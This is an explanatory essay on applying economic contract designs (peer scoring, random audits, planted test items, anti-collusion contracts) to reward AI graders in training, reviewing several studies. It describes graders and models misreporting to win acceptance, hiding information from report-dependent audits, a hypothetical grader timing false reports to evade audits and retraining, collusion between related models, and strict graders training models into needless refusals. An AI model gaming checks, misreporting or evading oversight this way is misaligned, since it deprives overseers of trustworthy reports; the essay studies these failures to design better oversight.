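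The developer can instead deduct γ from the grader's reward for each accepted output. The grader then gains nothing from acceptance and reports honestly, for the same reason that surplus burning removes an employer's temptation. The developer accepts the same outputs as with the reserve, so the deduction helps only when the developer needs the reported probabilities themselves, as is often the case in training. Under the reserve rule, a report of 0.7 can mean anything from 0.4 to 0.7, and no later correction can separate those outputs. The paper has no experiments on AI models, so it is unknown how strongly a trained grader would trade accuracy for acceptance.

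### Scoring against other graders

Many outputs, such as essays and advice, never have a known outcome. Peer scoring replaces the outcome with other graders' reports and rewards a grader for how well its own report predicts them.

Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents, who can be read as graders. Half of all outputs are good, and both graders form a high impression of them. The other half are flawed, and exactly one grader, chosen at random, notices the flaw and forms a low impression. A grader with a high impression therefore believes there is a 2/3 chance that the other's is also high. A grader with a low impression is certain that the other's is high.

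Rewarding the graders for agreeing would fail here. When one grader notices a flaw, the other has missed it, so the first would get a higher reward by reporting "high" too. Peer scoring instead treats each report as a forecast of the other grader's report. A report of "high" means a 2/3 probability that the other will report "high" and a 1/3 probability that it will report "low", while a report of "low" means certainty that the other will report "high". The score is twice the probability that the forecast gave to the other's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of the two forecast probabilities.

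| Grader's report | If the other reports "high" | If the other reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 2 × 2/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 | 2 × 1/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 |
| "Low" | 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 | 2 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

If the other grader is honest, a grader with a high impression expects a reward of 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 for telling the truth and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 for lying. A grader with a low impression expects 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. Lying therefore lowers either grader's expected reward by 2/9, and the developer doesn't need to know whether the output was good.

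The score a grader loses by lying has to outweigh whatever it can gain by lying. Suppose a grader gains 1 when the developer accepts an output, which happens only if both graders report "high". A grader that notices a flaw can then get the output accepted by reporting "high" anyway. Lying lowers the grader's score by 2/9, so the developer must multiply the scores by at least 4.5 to prevent this, since 4.5 × 2/9 = 1.

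Bergemann and colleagues prove that a developer can get agents to carry out any plan within their abilities by using large enough scores and a second term that cancels the agents' own interests. The theorem requires agents with different private information to have different beliefs about each other. A lie lowers an agent's expected score in proportion to the squared distance between the honest forecast and the false one. If the two forecasts put the probability of "high" at 70% and 68%, that distance would be only 0.0008, and the developer would have to multiply the scores by 1,250 to deter the lie. If the forecasts were identical, no multiple would be enough.

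Rewards must also have no upper limit, and the proof uses infinite penalties for actions outside the plan. A developer can increase the reward without spending money, but multiplying a noisy score by 1,250 multiplies the noise too. The developer also has to know what each kind of grader believes about the others, which is hard to imagine when nobody fully understands the grader's training.

### Peer prediction with language models

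A language model can supply the missing beliefs. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have several models answer the same question and use another model, the expert, to measure how well each answer predicts the others. The expert estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer, and the second model earns the increase in log probability. An answer that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 earns log 2.5, or about 0.92, while one that lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1 loses about 0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of answers.

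The expert doesn't have to know the right answer. Qiu and colleagues compare giving a well-informed answer to solving a tricky problem. Someone who has solved it can also guess where others will go wrong, while someone who hasn't can't predict the correct solution. Qiu and colleagues score answers, but a developer could score graders' written verdicts on other models' work in the same way.

The training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants and ran preference optimisation on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer scores. This recovered most of the truthfulness that a model had lost through earlier training to deceive. The expert had 0.135 billion parameters and no additional training, but its scores worked better than those of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters.

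Experiments also tested how well the scores identify honest models, using questions from 85 domains and models with up to 405 billion parameters. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap between the expert and the participants grew, even when the participants were more than 100 times as large.

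The theory behind the method doesn't quite cover these experiments. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all participants and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff. They call this assumption unrealistic and prove a second theorem for models with different beliefs, which guarantees approximate honesty if there are enough participants and experts. For multiple-choice questions with four options, moderate disagreement and a tolerance of 0.1, their formula gives roughly 1,500 of each. This assumes that their two measures of variability are both 1 and allows a 5% chance of failure. Fewer may be enough, but the second theorem doesn't explain the method's success in experiments with four copies of one model.

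Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask the judge whether two responses come from the same source, such as the same article, instead of which response is better. The score is the share of same-source pairs that the judge recognises, plus the share of different-source pairs it recognises, minus 1. A judge that recognises 90% of same-source pairs and 80% of different-source pairs gives a score of 0.7, and guessing gives 0.

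The method relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. If a model changes its response without new information, the response cannot share more information with another model's response than before. Distorting or omitting facts therefore cannot raise the true amount of shared information, which the score estimates.

Robertson and Koyejo tested this on ten sets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. For each set, they prompted GPT-4o-mini to play about 30 roles. Some roles preserved the source's information, while others distorted it or made little effort. The same model served as both kinds of judge. They measured the difference between good and problematic responses in standard deviations and counted a difference of more than 0.5 as success.

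| Method | Sets with a difference above 0.5 | Summaries of medical papers | Peer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source question | 10 of 10 | 6.53 | 1.82 |
| Quality judge with the source | 9 of 10 | 8.14 | 0.26 |
| Quality judge without the source | 4 of 10 | 3.25 | −1.69 |

Without the source, the quality judge preferred the problematic peer reviews. The paper's text reports six successes for this judge, but its detailed results show four. Giving the judge the source removed much of the gap. Robertson and Koyejo repeated two of the sets with the larger Llama-3.3-70B. On both, the quality judge with the source separated good from problematic responses more widely than the same-source question did. Those were the two sets where it had already done better with GPT-4o-mini, so the results don't show whether a larger judge would also catch up on the others. Still, peer comparison seems most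 useful when the developer can't give the judge the source.

The researchers also changed the surface form of the responses, for example by switching the case of every fifth character. On one set of summaries, they measured how often a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair in which one response was problematic (chance is 50%). The same-source method fell from 77% to between 71% and 76%, depending on the change. The quality judge that was given the source ranged from 54% to 67%, and the judge without it stayed near 50%.

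The same-source scores rose under all four changes, by 0.03 to 0.11, although the smallest rise was within the margin of error. This matters little in an evaluation as long as good responses still score higher than bad ones, but in training, a model would get more reward for adding a meaningless pattern that other responses share.

### When graders agree for the wrong reasons

The two-grader example also has an equilibrium in which one grader always reports "high" and the other always reports "low", without looking at the output. The first earns 1/9 and would earn −1 by switching, while the second earns 1 and would earn 7/9 by switching. The second grader even prefers this equilibrium to honesty, since honest graders earn 2/3 on average. Bergemann and colleagues' theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium but doesn't show that the graders will choose it. Under Qiu and colleagues' first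 theorem, graders have a better reason to choose honesty, but gradual training can still lead them to a worse equilibrium.

Graders can also agree because their reports share information that has nothing to do with quality. Robertson and Koyejo warn that a model could include as much detail from the source as possible, useful or not, to make its response overlap with others. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the model is adding information rather than distorting what it has. Robertson and Koyejo did not test this strategy, which training would probably find.

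Graders built on related models create a similar problem even when none of them acts strategically. If two graders pass every output that flatters the user and fail the rest, each one's reports perfectly predict the other's but contain no information about accuracy. Another grader that judges accuracy would predict their reports badly and earn less reward, so peer scoring would train it to share their bias.

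Whether comparing graders exposes a bias depends on the direction of the biases. Suppose one grader's target score for an output is 0.3 too high, another's is 0.3 too low, and each grader's loss is the squared difference between its score and its target. If the developer adds a penalty to each loss of 4.5 times the squared difference between the two graders' scores, the scores end up only 0.03 too high and 0.03 too low. This is a simple case of a design by Bergemann and colleagues, which also handles opposed biases of unequal size if the developer knows how they are related. If both targets are 0.3 too high, the graders already agree, so the penalty is zero and neither score changes.

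### Supervisors and peers

Getting honest ratings also involves more waste when the graders produce work of their own. *Relational contracts with subjective peer evaluations* (Deb, Li and Mukherjee, 2016) compares two ways for a firm to collect private ratings of its workers. With a separate supervisor as the evaluator, the firm can get full effort and honest ratings without any waste, even in a single period, whereas a single-period contract always wastes something if workers rate each other.

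The waste arises because a worker can shirk and lie at the same time. In an earlier draft, Deb and colleagues consider two workers who each see a private sign of the other's effort, while the firm sees only the team's result. If the firm cut pay only when the result was poor and both workers received bad ratings, a worker who shirked could avoid the cut by giving the other a good rating. Under the best single-period contract, a worker's pay therefore doesn't depend on their own report, and is cut only if the team's result and the co-worker's report are both the worst possible.

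For example, suppose a poor result and a bad rating each have a 10% chance when both workers try, and a 50% chance for a worker who shirks. The cut must then be 1/(0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.1), or about 4.2 times the cost of effort, and each worker takes it 1% of the time even when both try. As in other surplus-burning contracts, the money withheld must go to an outsider. The workers report honestly only because lying gains them nothing.

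Models that grade each other's outputs in the same training run are in the same position as these peers. With group-relative weights and four outputs, marking a rival down by one point raises a model's own weight by a quarter of a point. A developer can avoid this by using a separate model that only grades, or by ignoring a model's reports on outputs that compete with its own. A separate grader may still have favourites, a problem the draft leaves open because it assumes that workers care only about their own pay and effort.

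### Random checks and planted items

When outcomes are hard to obtain, a developer can audit a random sample of outputs and score the grader only on that sample. If the grader can't tell which outputs the developer will check, it has the same reason to be accurate on all of them. But the incentive weakens as the share of audited outputs falls. In the running example from Lovén and Tarkoma, checking one output in ten would raise γ/β from 0.09 to 0.9, above the limit of 0.36, so no bar would sort the outputs correctly. The developer can restore the original incentive by making each checked score count ten times as much, but this makes the grader's reward noisier.

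Random checks are inefficient for rare faults. If 1% of outputs contain a hidden fault, a grader that never examines them can always report a 1% chance of a fault and lose only 0.0099 per output under the quadratic score, so perfect detection would improve its reward by only that much. The developer can increase this incentive by planting items with known answers, such as programs with an inserted bug, among the ordinary outputs. If it plants faults in 10% of the items, a grader that never examines them loses about 0.097 per item, about ten times as much.

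Rahman proposed a similar solution in economics in 2012, calling it "monitoring the monitor". As Deb and colleagues describe it, the employer occasionally secretly asks a worker to shirk, and rewards the monitor for noticing. A monitor who always reports that everything is fine misses the reward, even if the worker never shirks unprompted. Deb and colleagues note that the scheme doesn't stop the employer from lying about the reports, but a developer doesn't have that temptation.

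Planted items work only if the grader can't recognise them, because a grader that can tell an inserted bug from a natural one can be accurate on the planted items and biased on everything else. They also test only for faults the developer thought of, whereas a random sample can reveal unexpected ones. The developer should exclude planted items from the graded model's update, because if the grader misses a fault, the update could reinforce it.

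### Audits that follow the report

A developer with a limited budget may want to use the grader's reports to decide what to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can reward misreporting. The models in the study explain their own answers and are not graders, but the same problem arises whenever a report affects its own chance of being audited.

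Each model answered a question and then reported, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input, such as a number in a mathematics problem, had influenced its answer. The researchers estimated the true influence by replacing one part three times and counting how often the answer changed. The model's penalty was the squared difference between its report and this estimate, applied only to the parts that the audit covered.

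Three replacements give a noisy estimate, so even an honest model loses something on average when audited. If the chance of an audit rises with the reported influence, the model can avoid that loss by reporting zero. Suppose two parts each have a true influence of 0.5, and the budget covers one of them.

| Model's report | Expected loss, audits follow the report | Expected loss, random audit |
|---|---|---|
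| 0.5 for both parts (honest) | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0 for both parts | 0 | 0.333 |

A bonus for every reported part that the audit covers doesn't solve this, because it gives the model a reason to claim that irrelevant parts mattered. Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving part of the audit budget for random checks. In this example, the reserved share has to exceed 25% for an honest report to earn a higher reward than a report of zero. If both parts had a true influence of 0.9, the estimates would be less noisy and 3.6% would be enough.

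The first simulation used influences estimated from 4,000 real cases and an agent that always chose the report with the best expected score. When audits depended on the reports, the agent reported 63.1% of the parts truthfully and set the other 36.9% to zero. When audits were random, it reported everything truthfully. When a tenth of the budget was reserved for random checks, it was truthful about 98% of the time.

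The researchers then gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a list of possible reports and told them to maximise their expected reward. When the prompt stated the expected reward of each report, the models almost always hid the influences if audits depended on the report and reported them truthfully if audits were random. When the prompt only described the audit rule, they adapted much less and chose the truthful report far less often. In games with repeated feedback, models hid more when audits depended on their reports, and the difference was clearer for the two strongest models over longer games.

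The first condition is a weak test of strategic behaviour, because the prompt included an instruction to pick the option with the highest reward shown. In the second, the models made limited use of the fact that parts rated zero would almost never be audited, even though the description included it. Current models therefore seem unlikely to work out such an incentive on their own. But if the developer trains a grader on the resulting scores, the update reinforces whichever reports score higher, even if the grader doesn't understand the audit rule.

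Developers can easily make the same mistake when auditing graders. If a developer checks only the outputs that a grader fails, the grader can avoid scrutiny by passing everything. The developer can still check some verdicts more often than others if it divides each audited loss by the chance of that audit. For example, it might check 20% of passes and multiply their losses by 5, and check 5% of fails and multiply their losses by 20. The expected loss from an inaccurate report is then the same however often the developer checks that kind of verdict, so the grader can't gain by choosing the verdict that is checked less often. Every verdict needs some chance of being checked, and the rarest checks have the largest multipliers, which again makes the reward noisier.

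## Where designs made for employees fail for trained models

Economists' designs for employees assume that workers work because they expect to be paid, already know how to do the job, and are separate people from their supervisors. Any of these assumptions may be false for a model in training. Some of the designs fail without them, although a few of employers' problems also disappear.

### Reward as an update

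An employee works harder when offered a bonus and can respond to a penalty the employer never imposes. Surplus burning, delayed verdicts and the threat of dismissal all depend on the employee anticipating consequences. In training, the reward arrives after the model has written its output and affects the model only by changing its parameters, so a penalty that is never imposed during training has no effect.

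Surplus burning has no direct counterpart in model training. If a developer responds to a poor group of outputs by taking two points off every score, the deduction cancels out, just as uniform leniency does. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general property of such training. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't reveal such a shift either, so a reward model trained on them has no fixed zero point for each prompt.

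A developer could deduct points only for bad outputs, but that is just ordinary grading. Dismissal doesn't carry over to trained models either, because discarding a model doesn't update it. It selects between models without changing how any of them behaves.

Delayed verdicts can work in training, but they slow it down. In the earlier two-period example, a lapse raises the expected penalty by 1 whether the employer settles after each period or, as in Fuchs's contract, waits for both evaluations, so a worker who understands the contract has the same reason to make an effort either way. A training run has to estimate that increase from the penalties that occur, and the rare, large penalties that come with waiting make the estimate noisier.

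If the chance of a penalty is p with effort and rises by d after one lapse, the number of episodes needed for a given precision is proportional to p(1 − p)/d².

| When the verdict comes | Penalty | Chance with effort | Chance after one lapse | Episodes needed, relative to immediate grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After each period | 2.5 | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| After two periods | 25 | 1% | 5% | 11 |
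| After three periods | 250 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 111 |

These figures count only the chance variation among episodes with effort. Including the variation after a lapse raises the factor for two periods from 11 to about 17.

The delay brings no benefit here, because Fuchs's contract reduces the value that the two parties destroy, and a low reward destroys none. The contract also requires that the worker not know the first result, but a model in training normally doesn't know it anyway. The developer updates the model only after the whole episode, so the model doesn't learn its score for one step before it attempts the next, unless the developer puts the score in its context.

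Some models do respond to rewards they expect. Højmark and colleagues found that the late o3 checkpoints they tested behaved differently depending on what they expected the grader to reward. Describing a penalty might influence such a model even if the developer never applied the penalty. But training would still reinforce whatever behavior scored well, so the developer could not rely on the description if the scores favored the behavior it was meant to discourage.

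### Learning as well as choosing

The contracts described earlier assume the worker's skill is fixed, so pay affects only how hard the worker tries and which mistakes they avoid. In training, the reward or loss also determines what the model learns, so a penalty that steers the model's choices correctly can still weaken its learning.

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found this in image classifiers. They trained networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays and objects in small photographs, and counted errors on one class 99 times as much as errors on any other. A hospital might want such weights because missing a case of pneumonia is far worse than a false alarm. They trained one version with the weights in the loss and another with an ordinary loss, then applied the weights to the second version's predictions. With two classes, this adjustment turns an estimated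 probability q of pneumonia into 99q/(99q + 1 − q), so 10% becomes 92%.

The researchers then judged both versions by the weighted loss, which should have favoured the network trained on it. But the other network did better on average over five runs in all seven settings.

| Class with extra weight | Loss with weights in training | Loss with weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
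| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

The final classifications differed less than the probabilities. Applying the weights afterwards improved the classifications in five settings, by up to 6%, and made no difference on average in the other two.

The weights can discourage learning. Suppose a set of X-rays all look 50% likely to show pneumonia, and a new feature would split them into two equal groups, with probabilities of 20% and 80%. Learning that feature reduces the ordinary expected loss by 28%. With 99-to-1 weights, it reduces the expected loss by only 15%, because the best weighted prediction was already 99% and the feature moves it only to 96% or 99.7%. Multiplying all the weights by a constant wouldn't help, because the developer would normally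 offset the change with a lower learning rate. Autor and colleagues also note that the weights strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so they could be useful where the early stages of learning are easy.

This problem can also arise with people, since the explanation borrows an economic model of people who choose how much to learn. Suppose a developer training a grader considers passing a harmful answer 99 times as bad as failing a harmless one. The classifier results suggest training the grader to estimate the probability of harm as accurately as possible, then passing only answers whose estimated probability is below 1%. The experiments did not include language models or reinforcement learning, so a developer should compare both approaches before choosing one.

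### Inheriting the grader's blind spots

A supervisor's odd tastes can change what an employee does, but the contracts are designed on the assumption that the employee's own preferences stay the same. Training can give a model the grader's tastes, and the model can keep them after the grader is no longer used.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". At their usual threshold, the graders accepted so many wrong answers that the models rarely learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the graders stricter. In some runs, the graders accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

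A strict judge has to reject many answers that it rates as probably correct. A judge based on Qwen gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but its threshold for accepting an answer was above 98%. Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, and this judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states.

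To confirm the cause, the researchers built a grader that copied another strict judge's rejections. They set its verdicts on those twelve answers by hand and changed nothing else.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals Llama then refused | Former-state capitals Qwen then refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages only two runs, but the pattern also appeared with a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as a grader with the answer key. Rejecting all twelve raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%.

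The models could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused under the Qwen judge. The strict judges would have rejected only some of the former-state capitals, but Llama also refused most of those its own judge would have accepted (62% to 95%, depending on the judge).

Very little of the graders' knowledge passed to the models. Even graders that knew the answers corrected only about one additional answer in a hundred on new questions. Wrong answers that a judge rewarded were also mostly limited to the training questions, where the judge rewarded its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

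These results extend the earlier evidence that scores can carry unrelated traits. The faint animal preferences that Kim and Choi studied did not detectably pass between model families. However, doubt about a recognisable kind of question passed from a Qwen judge to Llama, because Llama could identify former states without sharing anything with the judge.

A jury of five judges, deciding by majority vote, distinguished right from wrong answers better than any of its members. But when set to accept only 35% of answers, it still rejected eleven of Qwen's twelve former-state answers and ten of Llama's. After training with this jury, Qwen refused 85% of the capitals it had known, and Llama refused 95%. A looser jury, which accepted as many wrong answers as moderately strict single judges, rejected only two of Qwen's twelve answers and four of Llama's, compared with four to eight for the single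 judges. The researchers didn't train a model with the looser jury, so its effect on refusals is unknown.

Overall accuracy and abstention rates can fail to show that a model has stopped answering a category of questions. Per 100 new questions, models trained with strict judges declined 25.5 that they knew the answer to. A comparison group that was trained with random rejections and abstained equally often declined 26.6. A developer therefore has to break refusals down by kind of question. It can also check for the problem before training by giving the judge answers that the untrained model repeats consistently and counting the rejections in each category.

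A developer may not need a judge for this task. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and rewarded the majority answer if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, models trained this way scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of models trained with the answer key, and they refused only about a tenth of the former-state capitals they had known. The method did worse when the model was overconfident, so the developer still needs some labelled questions to choose the cut-off.

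The experiments covered only short factual answers from small models. In one attempt to study refusals more broadly, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so it is still unclear whether blind spots pass on in the same way in longer writing.

### Graders and models with a common origin

Subjective evaluation contracts treat the evaluator and the worker as separate parties, but the two can still collude. Economists have studied collusion inside organisations since at least Tirole (1986). *Monitoring and Collusion in Subjective Evaluations* (Hatada, 2023) adds collusion to the problem of unverifiable performance. In the paper, an employer has her own imperfect evaluation of the worker and can also hire a monitor who sees the worker's effort perfectly, but the worker can bribe the monitor to lie.

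In the best contract that prevents collusion, the worker earns a reward only if the monitor reports high effort, and the monitor also earns something for that report. If the monitor reports low effort, the employer pays the monitor only if her own evaluation is the worst possible. We can illustrate this with the numbers from the surplus-burning example, where effort costs 1 and a bad evaluation has a 10% chance with effort and a 50% chance without it.

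| Monitor's report | Worker receives | Monitor receives |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 1 | 0.25 |
| Low effort | 0 | 2.5 if the employer's evaluation is bad, otherwise 0 |

If the worker shirks, an honest monitor expects to earn 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. A false report of high effort would give the worker and monitor a combined 1.25, so the worker can't offer a bribe that leaves both better off. If the worker makes an effort, a false accusation earns the monitor 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 on average, the same as an honest report. The contract would burn the 2.5 when the monitor doesn't receive it, to keep the employer honest about her own evaluation, but this never happens if the worker makes an effort. The employer then pays 1.25 in total. Without a monitor she would pay 2.5, including an average of 0.25 that she burns.

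Hatada proves that hiring the monitor always benefits the employer in this economic model, even with the risk of collusion. But the contract works by making honesty worth more to the monitor than a bribe. If an AI grader shared a goal with another copy of the same AI model, it could favour that copy without receiving anything in return.

The developer can allow for a grader's preference for favourable verdicts on another model if it knows an upper limit on that preference. Suppose the grader values such a verdict at between 0 and 0.5, in addition to any reward. The reward for a confirmed accusation then has to rise from 2.5 to 3.75, and the reward for a favourable report from 0.25 to 0.375. This works only if the grader is itself being trained, since the rewards would have no effect on a frozen one.

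Models can also share mistakes without colluding, and no reward prevents this. A grader with the same weights as the graded model may have the same false belief and report it honestly. Choosing a grader from another company doesn't necessarily help. When Yue and Vance compared four judges from different laboratories, 76% to 88% of the correct answers that any one judge rejected were also rejected by at least two of the other three.

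Hatada's contract depends on the employer having some evidence of her own, and a developer needs the same. When the researchers gave the Qwen judge the correct answers, the models it trained at its usual threshold kept all the former-state capitals. When they made this judge as strict as the others, refusals again affected former states more than present-day ones, although less than with the judges that had no answers. Independent evidence reduced the problem but didn't make every threshold safe.

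### Graders that can be retrained

Many of the contracts also assume that preferences are fixed and that the designer knows their range. The reward menu, for example, needs extreme actions large enough for the most biased grader the developer might face. If the developer retrains the grader, a bound on its bias measured beforehand may no longer hold. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their theory, which doesn't cover a designer who changes the mechanism in response to past actions.

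The prospect of retraining can lead a grader that pursues a goal across cases to save its false reports for the outputs where they are worth most. Suppose audits catch 10% of false reports, and the developer retrains the grader after the first one caught, which ends its pursuit of that goal. A false report is worth 1 to the grader on most outputs but 100 on one output in a hundred. If the grader misreports on every output, an audit will catch it after about ten outputs, and it will have gained about 20 in total. If it misreports only on the valuable outputs, it can expect to make about ten false reports before an audit catches one, and to gain about 1,000 in total over a long run.

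The grader then does best by being accurate on 99% of outputs. A random check of 200 outputs would include only about two from the remaining 1%. If the developer can identify the outputs where a false verdict would do more damage, it can audit those more often. There is no evidence that current graders plan this way, but the example shows that the threat of retraining could make a grader's average accuracy misleading.

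Retraining causes a different problem even if the grader doesn't plan ahead. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a "solver" that produces work and an "auditor" that decides whether to have it checked, with both models in training. The auditor earns reward for catching bad work, but loses some for every audit and more for a false alarm. If the solver's work is nearly always good, audits lower the auditor's reward on average, so training makes it audit less. The solver can then get away with bad work again.

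In the balanced state, neither model gains by changing its behaviour. Let R be the auditor's reward for catching bad work, C the deduction for each audit and F the penalty for a false alarm. The share of work that is good is (R − C)/(R + F). The auditor checks a share Ω/D of the work, where Ω is the solver's gain from bad work that escapes and D is the solver's reward for good work minus its reward for bad work that the auditor catches. The table starts with R = 1, C = 0.1, F = 0.5, Ω = 0.2 and D = 1.

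| Rewards | Good work | Work audited | Bad work that escapes, as a share of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| D doubled to 2 | 60% | 10% | 36% |
| R raised to 4 | 87% | 20% | 11% |

Doubling the solver's penalty for bad work halves the number of audits, so more bad work goes undetected and the solver's work doesn't improve. Raising the auditor's reward for catching bad work does improve it. Agarwal and colleagues also find that training generally doesn't settle in the balanced state, so they recommend adjusting the rewards while both models learn.

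### Work that shapes the standard

In the economic models, the employer judges a worker by a standard the worker cannot change. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail in training from human feedback, because later reward models learn from data that includes the graded model's outputs.

A developer can keep a fixed set of test cases so that the standard doesn't drift with recent outputs. However, the model will learn during training to write outputs unlike those in the set, and the grader may judge them differently. Lamparth and colleagues show how this can hide the effect of a correction. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token it wrote. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions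 correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

They call this reward bias substitution, because the update moves the model from one feature the reward model favours to another. They also prove that a fixed test set can't reliably distinguish it from a successful correction, even if the developer knows the true quality of every output in the set. To tell them apart, the developer has to examine outputs from a model optimised with the corrected reward, and measure features besides the one it tried to correct. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed came with enough evidence to confirm that the bias had disappeared.

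They recommend testing a correction on at least two models and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside accuracy. The test that takes the least compute is to sample many outputs from each model and examine those that the corrected grader scores highest. This could reveal a new bias before a full training run reinforces it.

### What a developer can do that an employer cannot

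Training lacks some of the conditions that make employment contracts wasteful. The employer in Hatada's paper can't pay a worker less than zero, so without a monitor the employer pays 2.25 on average for effort that costs the worker 1. A developer can assign negative rewards and doesn't have to leave the model any surplus. The developer also spends nothing by increasing rewards, and Bergemann and colleagues use this to deter lies that an employer couldn't afford to deter. But scaling up every reward by the same factor has the same effect on the final model as lowering β, which magnifies any bias in the scores.

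A developer can also copy a grader, reset it and give each copy the same case with one detail changed, whereas an employer can't ask a supervisor to forget a verdict and judge the work again. The experiment with twelve capitals went further by changing a few verdicts and repeating the whole training run to see how the graded model would turn out. Yue and Vance also found that training Qwen on a frozen set of one judge's verdicts had the same effect as training it with the judge itself, and Qwen refused 82% of the former-state capitals in both cases. A developer could therefore edit a frozen set of verdicts and test each change in a small model before a larger run.

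Resetting could also help against a strategic grader. Suppose that for every case that affects training, the developer gives fresh copies of the grader nine test cases with known answers, and the copies can't tell which cases are tests. A false report then has a one in ten chance of benefiting the grader and a nine in ten chance of exposing it, so lying is worthwhile only if the benefit is more than nine times the penalty. Bergemann and colleagues suggest using uncertainty about being tested to discipline AI systems, but note that a model's beliefs about whether it is being tested depend on how realistic the test is.

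Agarwal and colleagues make the broadest case for applying economic ideas to AI. They start from Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. Becker and George Stigler later applied this reasoning to law enforcers, and proposed paying them enough to make corruption irrational, so that society relies less on choosing enforcers of good character. In the same way, a developer would design rewards that lead both the solver and the auditor to behave well, instead of trusting either model's values. The argument doesn't require models to think about rewards, because an incentive here means only that training makes some behaviour more likely.

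To test the approach, they trained a solver to write code or abstain, and an auditor to write a test that would expose a bug. Both started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. After each round, an algorithm chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well earlier choices had scored on separate problems. Correct code scored highest, bugs that the auditor caught earned some credit, abstaining earned a little, and undetected bugs scored lowest.

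The share of all responses that contained incorrect code fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, or with no auditor in training, it stayed at about 60%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, the trained solver wrote incorrect code for 57% of problems, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems overall than that solver, and it did worse than the model the researchers started with on their own measure of value.

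Each method had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The approach also relied on the benchmark's own tests to determine whether the code was correct, and so whether to reward the solver or the auditor. For essays or advice, the developer would need another grader for this, and the same doubts about bias would apply to it.
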